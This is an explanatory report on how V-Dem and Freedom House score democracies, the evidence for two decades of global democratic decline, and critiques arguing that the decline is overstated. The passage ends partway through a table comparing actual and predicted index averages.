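# How often democracies decline: what V-Dem and Freedom House data show, and how long a country's rating as a democracy can be trusted

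## How countries are scored and classified as democracies

Democracy indices rate how democratic each country's political system is, usually every year. Two dominate public discussion. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based in Gothenburg, Sweden, turns the judgements of several thousand country experts into scores going back to 1789. Freedom House, an American non-profit, has published yearly reports since 1972 on political rights and civil liberties in each country. Both report about two decades of decline, which has now reached long-standing democracies, including the United States.

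A rating describes a past year, but people rely on it for later years too. Some arguments about who should hold powerful AI, for example, assume that today's democracies will still be democracies decades from now. Whether a classification can support that assumption depends partly on how the raters reach it, especially where they draw the line between democracy and autocracy.

### From an expert's answer to a V-Dem score

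V-Dem relies on country experts for questions that can't be answered from legal texts, such as whether a legislature investigates the executive in practice. According to *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026), the project divides its questions into thematic surveys, on subjects such as elections, the judiciary and the media, and aims for at least five experts on every question for every country and year. Three of the five should be nationals or permanent residents of the country, with exceptions where taking part would be dangerous or independent experts are scarce. V-Dem excludes candidates with close ties to a political party or senior officials, and it keeps the experts' names secret.

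On a typical question, each expert picks one of five ordered answers, numbered 0 to 4, and rates their confidence from 1 to 100. Experts differ in what they call "severe" or "moderate", so a simple average of their answers would be misleading. V-Dem therefore uses an item response theory model, a type of statistical model that psychologists developed for scoring tests. The model assumes that each country has a true level of, for example, media freedom, which nobody observes directly. Each expert perceives that level with some error, then sorts it into one of the five answers using personal cut-off points. The model uses all the answers to estimate the true levels, each expert's cut-off points and how error-prone each expert is, all at the same time.

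If one expert gives a country a 3 and another gives it a 2, but the second also marks other cases lower than colleagues do, V-Dem's model treats the two answers as close to agreement. To compare how strictly experts rate, V-Dem has them score short descriptions of invented countries, called anchoring vignettes, and encourages them to rate real countries besides their own. About 600 experts, some 12 percent, have rated other real countries, covering 2.5 countries each on average. The model gives less weight to experts it estimates to be less reliable.

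The model produces a best estimate and a margin of error. The margin covers 68 percent of the probability under the model, roughly one standard deviation either side of the estimate, so there is about a one in three chance that the true value lies outside it. It widens when experts disagree or are few. The model can correct for differences between experts, but a change of mood that all of them shared would be much harder to detect. Whether that has happened is part of the dispute over how large the decline is.

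V-Dem then combines the estimates into indices that run from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) has five components, each also on a 0 to 1 scale: whether elected officials govern, whether elections are clean, freedom of association, the share of people with the vote, and freedom of expression, including access to independent sources of information. Coppedge and colleagues give the formula:

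EDI = ½ × (officials × elections × association × suffrage × expression) + ½ × (officials/8 + elections/4 + association/4 + suffrage/8 + expression/4)

The first half of the score is a product, so a zero in any one area makes that half zero. The second half is a weighted average, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. There are reasonable arguments for both approaches. The product, for example, reflects the fact that universal suffrage means little if the opposition cannot run. V-Dem has no strong reason to prefer either approach, so it gives them equal weight.

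Including the product makes the scale stricter than a weighted average alone. A country that scores 0.8 on all five components has a weighted average of 0.8 but a product of 0.33, so its EDI is 0.56. A country with perfect scores on four components and zero on suffrage has an EDI of 0.44.

The Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) adds the checks on government that elections do not supply. V-Dem averages three measures (equality before the law and individual liberty, judicial constraints on the executive, legislative constraints on the executive) into a liberal component index, or LCI, and combines it with the EDI:

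LDI = 0.25 × EDI^1.585 + 0.25 × LCI + 0.5 × EDI^1.585 × LCI

V-Dem chose the exponent 1.585 so that a country with an EDI of 0.5 and a perfect score on the liberal component gets exactly 0.5 on the LDI. To include the components' margins of error in the final scores, V-Dem repeats these calculations 900 times with values drawn from each component's range of likely values.

### From a score to a regime type

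Deciding whether a country with an EDI of 0.56 is a democracy requires a cutoff. V-Dem's yearly *Democracy Report* uses the cutoffs from *Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018). *RoW* sorts countries into four types, using two of the indices and a handful of individual questions on the 0 to 4 scale.

| Regime type | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Meets every condition for an electoral democracy; above 3 on access to justice for men, above 3 on access to justice for women, above 3 on transparent laws with predictable enforcement; above 0.8 on the liberal component index |
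| Electoral democracy | Above 2 on multiparty elections; above 2 on free and fair elections; above 0.5 on the EDI |
| Electoral autocracy | Fails at least one condition for an electoral democracy; above 1 on multiparty elections for both the chief executive and the legislature |
| Closed autocracy | Fails at least one condition for an electoral democracy; 1 or below on multiparty elections for the chief executive or the legislature |

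Lührmann and colleagues made the two questions about elections necessary conditions for classifying a country as a democracy, even though both already feed into the EDI. The EDI drew on 41 indicators, so a country with sham elections might otherwise have passed 0.5 on the strength of its other scores.

They concede that the 0.5 cutoff is arbitrary. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators go further in a commentary at the back of *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), arguing that countries in the same category may be quite different and that those in different categories may be very similar. The report's tables include examples of both. Malaysia and Zambia both have an EDI of 0.50 for 2025, to two decimals, but Malaysia is classified as an electoral democracy and Zambia as an electoral autocracy. Russia, at 0.17, is in the same category as Zambia. V-Dem's steering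 committee endorses the main indices but has never given RoW the same endorsement.

Lührmann and colleagues mark a country as ambiguous if the margin of error on any score used in the classification crosses a threshold. Macedonia (now North Macedonia) had an EDI of 0.53 in 2016, enough for an electoral democracy, but the lower end of its margin was 0.48, so they labelled it a "lower bound" case. The *Democracy Report* adds a minus sign to a country that might belong one category lower and a plus sign to a country that might belong one category higher. Countries whose margins straddle two categories form the grey zone, and those on the border between democracy and autocracy matter most for this report.

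### When a change counts as a change

Much of the year-to-year change in countries' scores is noise. V-Dem uses a rule called Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT) to decide when a country is really becoming more or less democratic. According to Nord and colleagues, a possible episode begins when a country's EDI changes by more than 0.01 in a year, and it counts as an episode once such changes add up to more than 0.1 within several years. They treat anything smaller as fluctuation.

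If a country starts at 0.80 and loses 0.03 a year, it has lost 0.09 after three years, and V-Dem does not yet list it. In the fourth year the loss reaches 0.12, V-Dem adds the country to the list, and the ERT rule dates the episode back to the first year of decline. This caution delays listing, so the newest cases are the most likely to be missing.

The rule uses only the EDI, although the report then uses LDI scores to display the countries identified. The rule also does not depend on whether a country crosses the 0.5 line. A country can lose 0.15 and have an episode while remaining clearly a democracy, and another can fall from 0.52 to 0.48 and change category without having an episode.

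### Freedom House and two other measures

Freedom House's yearly survey, *Freedom in the World*, measures rights and liberties as people can use them in practice. It has 25 questions, each scored from 0 to 4. Ten cover political rights, for a maximum of 40 points, and fifteen cover civil liberties, for a maximum of 60. *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), for example, gives the United States 4 on whether its head of government came to office through free and fair elections, 3 on whether the electoral framework is fair and impartially run, and 2 on whether elected officials actually determine policy. The country's totals are 32 for political rights and 49 for civil liberties, or 81 out of 100.

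Analysts propose Freedom House's scores, and its staff and a panel of outside advisers review them before publication. They agree on each score through discussion, whereas V-Dem collects separate answers and combines them with a statistical model. Freedom House's scores therefore come without a margin of error.

A country's status (Free, Partly Free or Not Free) depends on its totals for political rights and civil liberties. Freedom House sorts each total into one of seven bands, from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), and averages the two bands. An average of 2.5 or better makes a country Free, 3 to 5 makes it Partly Free, and 5.5 or worse makes it Not Free. Both American totals fall in band 2, so the United States is Free. Near the edges of the bands, countries with the same combined score can get different statuses. A country with 30 points for political rights and 42 for civil liberties is Free,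 while one with 29 and 43 is Partly Free, although both add up to 72.

This report also refers to two other measures. Polity, a long-running American dataset, scores countries from −10 to 10. Its creators suggest treating scores of 6 and above as democracy, −6 and below as autocracy, and those in between as "anocracy". The Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy applies a series of yes-or-no conditions in a fixed order, starting with whether a country holds elections and moving up through multiparty competition to universal suffrage. A country's score is the number of conditions it meets before the first one it fails.

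These measures mostly agree. Lührmann and colleagues compared RoW's division into democracies and autocracies with others for each country and year, and found that it matched Polity's in 92.1 percent of cases and Freedom House's in 88.8 percent. The figures rose to 94.3 and 93.3 percent when they left out the countries that RoW marks as ambiguous, so a good part of the disagreement is over countries close to a dividing line between categories.

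### Words for decline

Nord and colleagues use "autocratization" for any substantial move away from democracy, whatever the country's starting point. "Democratic backsliding" is autocratization that begins in a democracy. It becomes "democratic breakdown" when the country no longer meets the minimum standard for a democracy. In V-Dem's data, Hungary went from backsliding to breakdown. It was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán took office in 2010 and has been an electoral autocracy since 2018. When autocratization halts and renewed democratization follows within about five years, V-Dem calls the sequence a "U-turn".

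Scholars disagree about what counts as backsliding. *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (Baron, Blair and colleagues, 2024) lists several open disputes, including whether to count a leader breaking democratic norms when no institution changes, a failed coup, or a failed attempt to overturn an election. Because of these disputes, two careful observers can watch the same events and disagree about whether a country is backsliding.

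Researchers agree more about how democracies usually decline now. In 2016, the political scientist Nancy Bermeo used the term "executive aggrandizement" for cases where an elected leader gradually weakens the institutions that limit the leader's power. Baron and colleagues mention laws and decrees that shift power from other branches of government to the executive, curbs on the media, and the removal of limits on re-election. Each step may be legal, and elections continue throughout. Unlike a coup, which removes the government from outside on a specific date, aggrandizement has no obvious moment at which democracy ends, so the date of a breakdown depends heavily on the measure's threshold.

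Democratic decline can lead to "competitive authoritarianism", a term Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way introduced in 2002 for regimes where elections are real and seriously contested, but the incumbent abuses state power so much that they are no longer fair. Opposition parties operate legally and sometimes win, but they face hostile courts, tax inspectors and broadcasters. Most of these regimes would count as electoral autocracies in RoW, a wider category that also includes countries where multiparty elections are mostly for show.

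A base rate is how often something has happened among comparable cases. If 10 of 200 comparable democracies broke down within a decade, the base rate is 5 percent, which is a sensible starting estimate for a similar democracy before looking at its particulars. Most disagreement is about which cases are comparable. All democracies since 1900 are a very different comparison group from rich democracies that have lasted fifty years. In this report, an "established democracy" is a country that has been democratic without a break for about 20 years or more, unless another cut-off is stated.

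A hazard rate is the chance that a democracy that exists at the start of a year breaks down during that year. If the hazard rate h is constant, the probability of surviving n years is (1 − h)^n. For illustration, a rate of 1 percent a year gives a 22 percent chance of breakdown within 25 years, and a rate of 0.1 percent gives a chance of about 2.5 percent. Real hazard rates need not be constant, and may depend on a country's wealth, the age of its democracy, and whether backsliding has begun.

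### Mexico, a country near the line

Nord and colleagues classify Mexico as an electoral autocracy with a plus sign, and say it entered that category in 2024. They trace the decline to the 2018 election of Andrés Manuel López Obrador and his party, MORENA. The party now controls the executive, holds a majority in the legislature, and has introduced popular elections for judges.

Mexico is classified as an autocracy because its EDI for 2025 is 0.47, and an electoral democracy needs more than 0.5. A country has to meet all three conditions, so this shortfall rules Mexico out however experts rated its elections. But the margin of error is 0.055 either way, so the upper end of the range is 0.525, above the threshold. If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve, there is about a 3 in 10 chance that Mexico's true EDI is above 0.5, a considerable doubt that the label "autocracy" doesn't show.

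Mexico's liberal component is 0.36, clearly below the 0.8 required for a liberal democracy. Entering its electoral score of 0.47 and liberal score of 0.36 into the LDI formula gives 0.076 + 0.090 + 0.054 = 0.22, which matches V-Dem's published figure.

Freedom House moved Mexico from Free to Partly Free, its middle category, in its 2011 edition because of criminal violence and attacks on local officials, and has kept it there since. V-Dem lowered Mexico's category more than a decade later, for a different reason. The two organizations measure different things. Freedom House measures how much freedom people have, regardless of who restricts it, and a criminal gang that intimidates a mayor reduces that freedom. V-Dem's RoW classification is based on whether rulers answer to voters through fair elections and the freedoms that make elections meaningful.

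Freedom House and V-Dem also combine scores differently. Freedom House adds up points, so a loss on one question lowers the total by the same amount however the country does on the others. Half of the EDI is the product of its components, so a loss in one also reduces the contribution of all the others. If freedom of expression falls to 0.4 in the earlier example of a country with 0.8 on every component, the weighted average drops from 0.8 to 0.7, as it would in an additive measure. The EDI drops from 0.56 to 0.43, which moves the country into the autocracy category.

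Lührmann and colleagues object that Freedom House's "Partly Free" status leaves open which Partly Free countries are democracies. Researchers who need a yes-or-no classification have had to choose their own cut-off, and Lührmann and colleagues cite a count of at least 14 ways of doing this with Freedom House's ratings. For example, Freedom House and V-Dem disagree about Mexico if Partly Free countries count as democracies, but agree if only Free countries do.

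The choice of classification affects any estimate of how often democracies fail. A researcher using RoW will count a breakdown in Mexico in 2024, unless they exclude grey-zone cases. Freedom House's statuses show no breakdown there that year.

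## The case that democracy has been declining worldwide for two decades

V-Dem and Freedom House both find that democracy is declining worldwide, though they can disagree about individual countries such as Mexico. Freedom House has recorded more declines than improvements every year since 2006. In V-Dem's data, the number of countries moving away from democracy overtook the number moving toward it in 2012, and the gap has widened since.

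### Two decades of losses

Freedom House lowered the scores of 54 countries for 2025 and raised those of 35. It was the twentieth year in a row with more declines than improvements. Improvements last outnumbered declines in 2005, by 83 to 52. The tally doesn't reflect the size of each change, so Guinea-Bissau, which lost 8 points after a coup, counts the same as Iran, which lost 1. The streak also includes 2022, when 35 countries declined and 34 improved.

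The total changes in scores since 2005 are stronger evidence of decline than the streak. At least 24 countries and territories have lost 20 points or more on Freedom House's 100-point scale, while only four have gained that many. Mali lost the most (53 points) and Bhutan gained the most (40). Freedom House attributes the largest declines to armed conflict, military coups, elected leaders who weaken democratic institutions, and autocrats who step up repression. A coup in 2012 took Mali from Free to Not Free within a year. Azerbaijan was already Not Free in 2005, and its score has since dropped from 33 to 6.

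Under V-Dem's ERT rule, a country counts as autocratizing only if it loses more than 0.1 on the EDI. Even so, Nord and colleagues find 44 countries autocratizing and 18 democratizing in 2025, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005. Twenty-eight of the 44 were democracies when their decline began, and the other 16 were autocracies that have become harsher. The 44 include several of the world's most populous countries, and 41 percent of people now live in an autocratizing country, up from 9 percent in 2005.

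| Region | Autocratizing | Democratizing | Some of the autocratizing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 12 | 7 | Mali, Niger, Mozambique |
| Eastern Europe | 11 | 2 | Hungary, Serbia, Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 6 | 4 | Mexico, Argentina, Peru |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 5 | 4 | Indonesia, the Philippines |
| South and Central Asia | 4 | 1 | India, Pakistan |
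| Western Europe and North America | 4 | 0 | United States, United Kingdom, Italy, Greece |
| Middle East and North Africa | 2 | 0 | Kuwait, Libya |

Declines outnumber gains in every region. Seven members of the European Union are on V-Dem's list. The United States, the United Kingdom and Italy, three of the four countries in the Western group, joined it only this year. Freedom House uses different regions but finds a similar spread for 2025: 18 declines and 11 improvements in Africa, 12 and 6 in the Americas, and 11 and 6 in Asia and the Pacific. In Eurasia, its region for Russia and several other post-Soviet states, three countries declined and none improved.

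### Fewer liberal democracies, harsher autocracies

The number of liberal democracies, RoW's top category, peaked at 45 in 2009 and fell to 31 by 2025. Over the same period, the number of electoral democracies rose from 46 to 56. Nord and colleagues warn against reading that rise as good news, because it largely reflects countries dropping out of the top category. These countries still hold free elections, but their courts and legislatures constrain the government less than they used to.

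The total number of democracies has fallen less, from a peak of 95 in 2016 to 87 in 2025, and the evidence for this fall is weaker than for the fall in liberal democracies. V-Dem places 13 of today's democracies and 8 of today's autocracies in the grey zone, so the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95, the same as the 2016 peak. If all ten electoral democracies that V-Dem marks with a plus sign were really liberal ones, the number of liberal democracies would be 41, still below the 45 in 2009, although some countries must have been borderline then too.

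The number of closed autocracies, the lowest category on the scale, rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025. Some of these countries had coups, and others stopped holding meaningful multiparty elections.

Freedom House's categories, however, show little change at the top of the scale. It rated 46 percent of countries Free in 2005 and 45 percent in 2025. Of the 87 countries that were Free at the start, 76 were also Free at the end, and the average score of Free countries fell by only 2 percent. Most of the decline was lower on the scale. The number of Not Free countries rose from 45 to 59, and their average score fell by almost 23 percent. Nineteen countries fell from Partly Free to Not Free, while nine rose from Partly Free to Free. Freedom House also lists electoral democracies, a looser category than Free. That list had 106 countries in both 2024 and 2025, according to Democracy Without Borders'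 *Global freedom declined for two consecutive decades* (2026).

V-Dem shows serious losses among the strongest democracies and Freedom House shows few, in large part because their top categories differ in breadth. RoW sets demanding conditions for a liberal democracy, whereas a country can decline a good deal and still be rated Free by Freedom House. The United States has lost 12 Freedom House points since 2005 and is still Free, but V-Dem moved it down to electoral democracy for 2025. Hungary fell far enough to change category in both surveys. Its Freedom House score dropped from 93 to 65, and it lost its Free status in the ratings for 2018, the first year V-Dem classed it as an autocracy.

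### The freedoms that fell most

Freedom of expression is among the worst losses in both surveys. Freedom House's *After 20 Years of Global Decline* (2026) reports that the world average fell 17 percent for personal expression and 15 percent each for media freedom and due process, the three items with the largest declines. Nearly all of the other 22 items also fell, but by less.

V-Dem compares each country with itself ten years earlier. Nord and colleagues count a component as having changed only if it moved by at least 0.05 and the margins of error for the two years do not overlap, which filters out most of the noise. Between 1990 and 2000, freedom of expression improved in 52 countries and declined in 5. Between 2015 and 2025, it improved in 11 and declined in 44. Freedom of association improved in 54 countries and declined in 2 in the earlier decade, but improved in only 5 and declined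 in 24 in the later one. Clean elections improved in 43 countries and declined in 17 in the earlier decade, and improved in 7 and declined in 22 in the later one. The 44 declines in freedom of expression match the number of autocratizing countries only by coincidence, since the two counts use different tests.

Government censorship of the media worsened in 44 countries, the most for any single question that V-Dem asks its experts. Freedom of academic and cultural expression declined in 41 countries, and both self-censorship by journalists and repression of civil society groups worsened in 39. Political torture worsened in 33, which put it among the twenty most widespread declines for the first time. Nine of those twenty declines concern expression, and only two concern elections.

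That fits the sequence Nord and colleagues describe, in which freedom of expression is often the first to decline when a country autocratizes, while elections tend to continue. It also means that much of the case for decline rests on expert judgments, such as how far journalists censor themselves, a point that critics of the surveys emphasize.

### The average country and the average person

Every one of V-Dem's world averages has fallen, but by very different amounts. The differences come entirely from how much each country counts. Nord and colleagues calculate the average LDI in four ways:

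| Weighting | Peak | Fall since the peak | Last time the level was this low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country counts equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 1978 |
| By land area | not stated | not stated | 1989 |
| By size of economy (GDP) | 0.60 in 2000 | over 36% | Lowest in over 50 years |

A hypothetical world of five countries shows how this happens. One country has 600 million people and a score of 0.6. The other four have 100 million people each and score 0.5. The average across countries is 0.52, and the average weighted by population is 0.56. Suppose the large country then falls to 0.3 while each of the small ones rises to 0.6. The average across countries rises slightly to 0.54, but the average weighted by population falls by a quarter, to 0.42.

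In the real data, the large country is India. Its LDI has fallen by 0.309 since 2008, and it has about 18 percent of the world's people, so its decline lowers the population-weighted average by roughly 0.055. That is a little under half of that average's total fall since 2003, which is about 0.12. But India accounts for only about 4 percent of the fall in the average that counts countries equally. The two averages also differ within South and Central Asia, where the one that counts countries equally has been fairly stable, while the population-weighted one is back at its 1976 level.

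India also accounts for most of the change in the share of people living in free or democratic countries. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports that 21 percent of the world's people live in Free countries, down from 46 percent two decades ago. India's move to Partly Free in the ratings for 2020 accounts for about 18 points of that 25-point drop. By V-Dem's count, the share of people living in autocracies rose from 50 to 74 percent between 2005 and 2025, and India's reclassification as an electoral autocracy accounts for about 18 points of the rise.

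Nord and colleagues report both kinds of average but give more attention to the one weighted by population. They argue that democracy means rule by the people, so the world's level of democracy should depend on how many people enjoy it. In their view, progress in Seychelles or Timor-Leste does not make up for decline in India or the United States. In a V-Dem Institute (2026) statement, Staffan Lindberg, who founded the institute and co-wrote the report, adds that large countries have the economic and political weight to change international organizations, norms and trade.

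The first reason is persuasive if the question is how much of humanity lives under democratic government. It's less helpful for judging how likely a particular democracy is to fail. Estimating those odds requires counting countries, so India's decline is one case, however many people it affects, and it tells us little about the odds in Denmark or Uruguay. The country-by-country decline is much milder, at 10 percent from the peak, and has been statistically significant only since 2020.

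Size could still matter for Lindberg's second reason, if decline in large democracies makes smaller ones less secure. Freedom House gives some evidence of how that might happen. In 2025 the American government cancelled about $80 billion in foreign aid, and in July it told its diplomats to largely stop commenting on whether foreign elections were fair. Several European governments have also cut their aid budgets. Groups that monitor elections and report on corruption have lost funding as a result, but it is too early for either survey to show whether this loss will cause more democracies to fail.

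The GDP-weighted average is harder to interpret than the others because it can fall without any country becoming less democratic. China's economy has grown much faster than those of most democracies since 2000, so its very low score counts for more each year. The measure is best read as the share of economic power that democracies hold. Nord and colleagues attribute the sharp drop between 2024 and 2025 to democratic decline in the United States.

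### The comparison with the 1930s

In a 2026 article, *Fifty Years of the Third Wave(s)*, Lindberg claims that the present wave of autocratization is worse than that of the 1930s. The idea of waves comes from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who saw democracy as having spread in three surges, the last beginning with Portugal's revolution in 1974. Lindberg pairs each surge with a reversal. Re: Russia's *Autocracy 2025* (2026) dates the first reversal from the mid-1920s to the early 1940s, the second from the early 1960s to the late 1970s, and the third from the late 1990s to the present.

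Lindberg applied the ERT rule to V-Dem's data back to 1900, so a decline in 1933 has to meet the same criteria as one in 2023. The current wave contains 105 episodes of autocratization in 75 countries over 25 years. Nord and colleagues call it unprecedented "in length, scope, and magnitude".

Democratic decline now affects a larger share of the world's countries and population than it did between the wars, and the current wave has lasted longer, according to a speech Staffan Lindberg gave in April 2026. The European Center for Populism Studies (ECPS) published an account of it, *Keynote by Professor Staffan I. Lindberg* (2026). The shares matter because the world has far more countries now than in the 1930s, so more of them can decline. Drawing on V-Dem's newer data, Lindberg also said that about 85 countries had experienced significant democratic erosion since 2000.

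These comparisons measure how widespread the decline is but are much less informative about how deep it goes, because every episode counts the same, whatever its size. Croatia, which has been in an episode since 2012 but is still an electoral democracy, counts as one episode, and so does Germany, which went from a competitive republic to a one-party dictatorship within months in 1933. Lindberg acknowledges the difference. According to Re: Russia, the article finds that the present wave is moving much more slowly than those of the twentieth century and usually stops short of their violence and entrenched dictatorships.

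The present wave also follows the largest expansion of democracy on record. Lindberg counts 149 episodes of democratization in 110 countries between 1970 and 2024. As a result, many more countries have scores high enough to fall, since a country already close to zero cannot drop by another 0.1. A good part of the expansion has survived, and V-Dem now counts 87 democracies, up from 36 fifty years ago. The claim about the 1930s is well supported if it means that more of the world is moving away from democracy at once. It would be wrong to conclude that the world is less democratic than it was then, or that the typical decline is as severe.

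### Whether the wave has peaked

The number of autocratizing countries reached a record 50 in 2021 and had fallen to 44 by 2025. Nord and colleagues raise the possibility that autocratization has peaked, but give several reasons to doubt it.

Eleven countries left V-Dem's list of autocratizing countries this year and ten joined, so the total has stayed fairly steady while the number of countries that have been through a decline has grown. Countries can also leave the list because they have become stable autocracies, as Russia and Türkiye have. The count for recent years is provisional because the ERT rule identifies new cases late, and V-Dem has already revised the 2021 figure upward. In last year's report, the V-Dem Institute (2025) counted 45 countries autocratizing in 2024 and saw no sign of a slowdown.

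Freedom House's figures give some independent support for a peak, because the survey uses its own analysts and questions, and its yearly tally includes declines before losses have built up. Re: Russia calculates that an average of 69 countries a year declined between 2015 and 2020, compared with 52 a year since then. That is a substantial drop, but it began right after pandemic restrictions helped make 2020 Freedom House's worst year, so part of it may be a return to normal.

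If fewer countries declined, the losses would slow, but reversing them would require more countries to improve. The number of democratizing countries in V-Dem's data has stayed around 18 to 20 for fifteen years, after a high of 73 in 1992. Newer evidence shows no recovery either. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2026* (2026), published in September by an intergovernmental organization based in Stockholm, describes stagnation overall, with marked declines in the credibility of elections, the effectiveness of legislatures, freedom of expression and access to justice. Arete News' *Democratic decline is raising risks of conflict, global report warns* (2026) reports that the decline in that survey has run for eleven years. However, International IDEA builds its indices partly from V-Dem's data, so its agreement with V-Dem is weaker evidence than Freedom House's.

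## The case that the decline is overstated

Democracy scores could have fallen over the past fifteen years because the experts who score countries became stricter, even if politics had stayed the same. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng looked instead at things that anyone can count, such as how often governments lose elections. They found little sign of a global decline up to about 2020.

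Little and Meng accept that some countries have backslid, such as Hungary and Venezuela, but they argue that the evidence is too weak to show the world as a whole becoming less democratic. Their article appeared in a journal alongside a set of replies, including one from people who run V-Dem and one from Freedom House. Researchers have since run new tests.

### What anyone can count

Little and Meng treat an indicator as objective if several qualified people with the same information would record the same thing. By that standard, a winner's vote share is objective, unlike a verdict on whether an election was "free and fair". They focus on elections because they see democracy mainly as a system in which governments can lose elections and accept the result. They also reason that leaders ban parties, take over the media or put loyalists in charge of elections to stay in power, so if more leaders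 were succeeding, fewer would lose elections.

Their election figures come mainly from NELDA, a dataset of elections from 1945 to 2020, and the World Bank's Database of Political Institutions. Most of the series start in 1980, and each country counts equally.

| Indicator | Trend |
|---|---|
| How often the incumbent party loses | Rose until 2000, no clear pattern since |
| Winner's share of presidential votes or legislative seats | Generally falling since 1980 |
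| Ruling party's years in power, capped at 20 | Roughly flat |
| Executive controls every lawmaking chamber | Over 70% of countries before the 1990s, about 55% around 2010 |
| Multiparty competition, on a 0 to 1 scale | Rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, stable since |
| Suspended elections, breached term limits, opposition boycotts | Rare, and stable for 20 years |
| Term limits in the constitution | Flat in recent decades |
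| Constitutional rules for succession and for removing the leader | Slightly more common |
| Attempts to evade term limits | No clear trend from 2000 to 2018 |
| Journalists jailed | Rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered | Falling since about 2008 |

Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their last permitted term 234 times. They made a serious attempt to stay in office in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34. All 60 attempts took place in authoritarian or hybrid regimes, and the number of attempts per year peaked in 2006, before most scholars were paying attention to backsliding.

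Only the jailing of journalists has clearly worsened. Replying for Freedom House in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (2024), Gorokhovskaia objects that even counts of journalists killed and jailed can mislead. In Russia, 31 journalists were killed before 2010 and six afterwards, yet independent media now operate only from abroad. In Nicaragua, two journalists have been murdered since 1993, and two were in prison when Gorokhovskaia wrote. Those figures leave out the 20 independent news outlets that closed in 2021 under government pressure, and the ink and paper that officials seized from newspapers.

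Gorokhovskaia accepts much of the finding on elections. Freedom House's scores for the electoral process stayed roughly level from 2005 to 2022, while those for free expression, the rule of law and freedom of association fell. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much those losses matter. Little and Meng expect these losses to show up in election results eventually. Gorokhovskaia replies that attacks on rights do lasting harm even when the leader behind them loses, as in Brazil after Jair Bolsonaro's defeat in 2022, and that rights often deteriorate before elections become less competitive.

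### Twelve facts in one index

Little and Meng put twelve of their indicators on a 0 to 1 scale and average them, leaving out the counts of journalists and of attempts to evade term limits. The index rose sharply at the end of the Cold War and has kept rising slowly since 2000, and in 2020 it was close to its highest level ever. When countries are weighted by population, the index drops from about 2018, but most of that drop disappears without India and China.

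An average could hide losses in democracies behind gains in autocracies, so Little and Meng examined the two groups separately. They found the index roughly flat in both for twenty years. They also found that fewer countries now make large moves in either direction than in earlier decades, and V-Dem's and Freedom House's scores show the same pattern.

V-Dem researchers Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues criticize the index itself in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They point out that it gives China a perfect score from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. China's score then falls to 0.75, solely because Xi Jinping removed term limits. Turkey gets its best score, 0.95, in 1980, the year of a military coup.

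These results have two causes. First, many of the indicators are very easy to score well on. On one seven-point scale of legislative competition, for example, a country gets the top score as long as its largest party holds less than 75 percent of the seats. Second, data are missing. China has values for only four of the twelve indicators, and across all countries and years, 43 percent of cases lack values for at least a quarter of the indicators. The gaps are more common where V-Dem's EDI is falling, so the world average partly leaves out the countries that matter most to the dispute.

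Little and Meng had warned that the index was not a democracy score for individual countries. Their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), repeats this and says the index only summarizes trends. This fairly answers the objection about oddities in single countries, since random errors tend to cancel out in an average. It doesn't answer the problem of the low bar, because an indicator already at its maximum cannot register a mild decline anywhere. Knutsen and colleagues find that eight of the twelve indicators have this kind of problem. Little and Meng's case is best judged on the other four: the winner's vote share, the winner's seat share, the ruling party's years in power, and whether the incumbent party lost.

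A comparison of Turkey and Brazil supports the criticism. In *An Events-Based Approach to Understanding Democratic Erosion* (2024), Baron, Blair and Gottlieb compare the index with the Democratic Erosion Event Dataset, which lists acts such as purges of officials, repression of the media and court rulings against the executive. Seven of the twelve indicators did not change in Turkey between 2000 and 2020, a period in which Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government repressed the opposition and expanded the president's powers. Seven also did not change in Brazil. Baron and colleagues argue that event records can help reconcile conflicting measures by showing what explains a change in a country's score.

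However, the dataset can't confirm that the experts are right. According to the Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Learn About The Democratic Erosion Event Dataset Methodology*, a country enters the dataset only after its score on V-Dem's LDI drops far enough, and the coders work partly from Freedom House's annual reports. A country that V-Dem had wrongly marked down would also be eligible, and coders could probably find some troubling events there.

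Knutsen and colleagues also reject the division between objective and subjective measures. NELDA's coders have to make judgments too, and two coders of the same case agree 83 percent of the time on average, and only 58 percent on the question with the least agreement. Little and Meng reply that V-Dem's own codebook separates factual questions from those given to experts. Coders' standards are much less likely to have shifted over time for a party's share of seats than for the fairness of an election, and that is the important difference for this dispute.

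### How much decline the facts support

In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues collected 26 observable facts about each country, such as the largest parties' vote shares, changes of government and the share of people with the vote. To avoid having to decide how much each fact should count, they trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to reproduce V-Dem's EDI from those facts. They used only the years from 1900 to 1999 for training, before talk of backsliding could have influenced anyone. The model's predictions for 2000 to 2022 estimate how experts would have scored the facts from those years by the old standards.

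They did the same for Freedom House and Polity, with all three on a 0 to 1 scale and 167 countries counting equally:

| Measure | Actual average, from peak to last year | Predicted average, from peak to last year |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's EDI | 0.531 (2012) to 0.494 (2022) | 0.553 (2017) to 0.542 (2022) |
| Freedom House | 0.586 (2005) to 0.526 (2022) | 0.652 (2017) to 0.641 (2022) |
| Polity | 0.710 (2015) to 0.705 (2018) | 0.710 (2016) to 0.688 (2022) |

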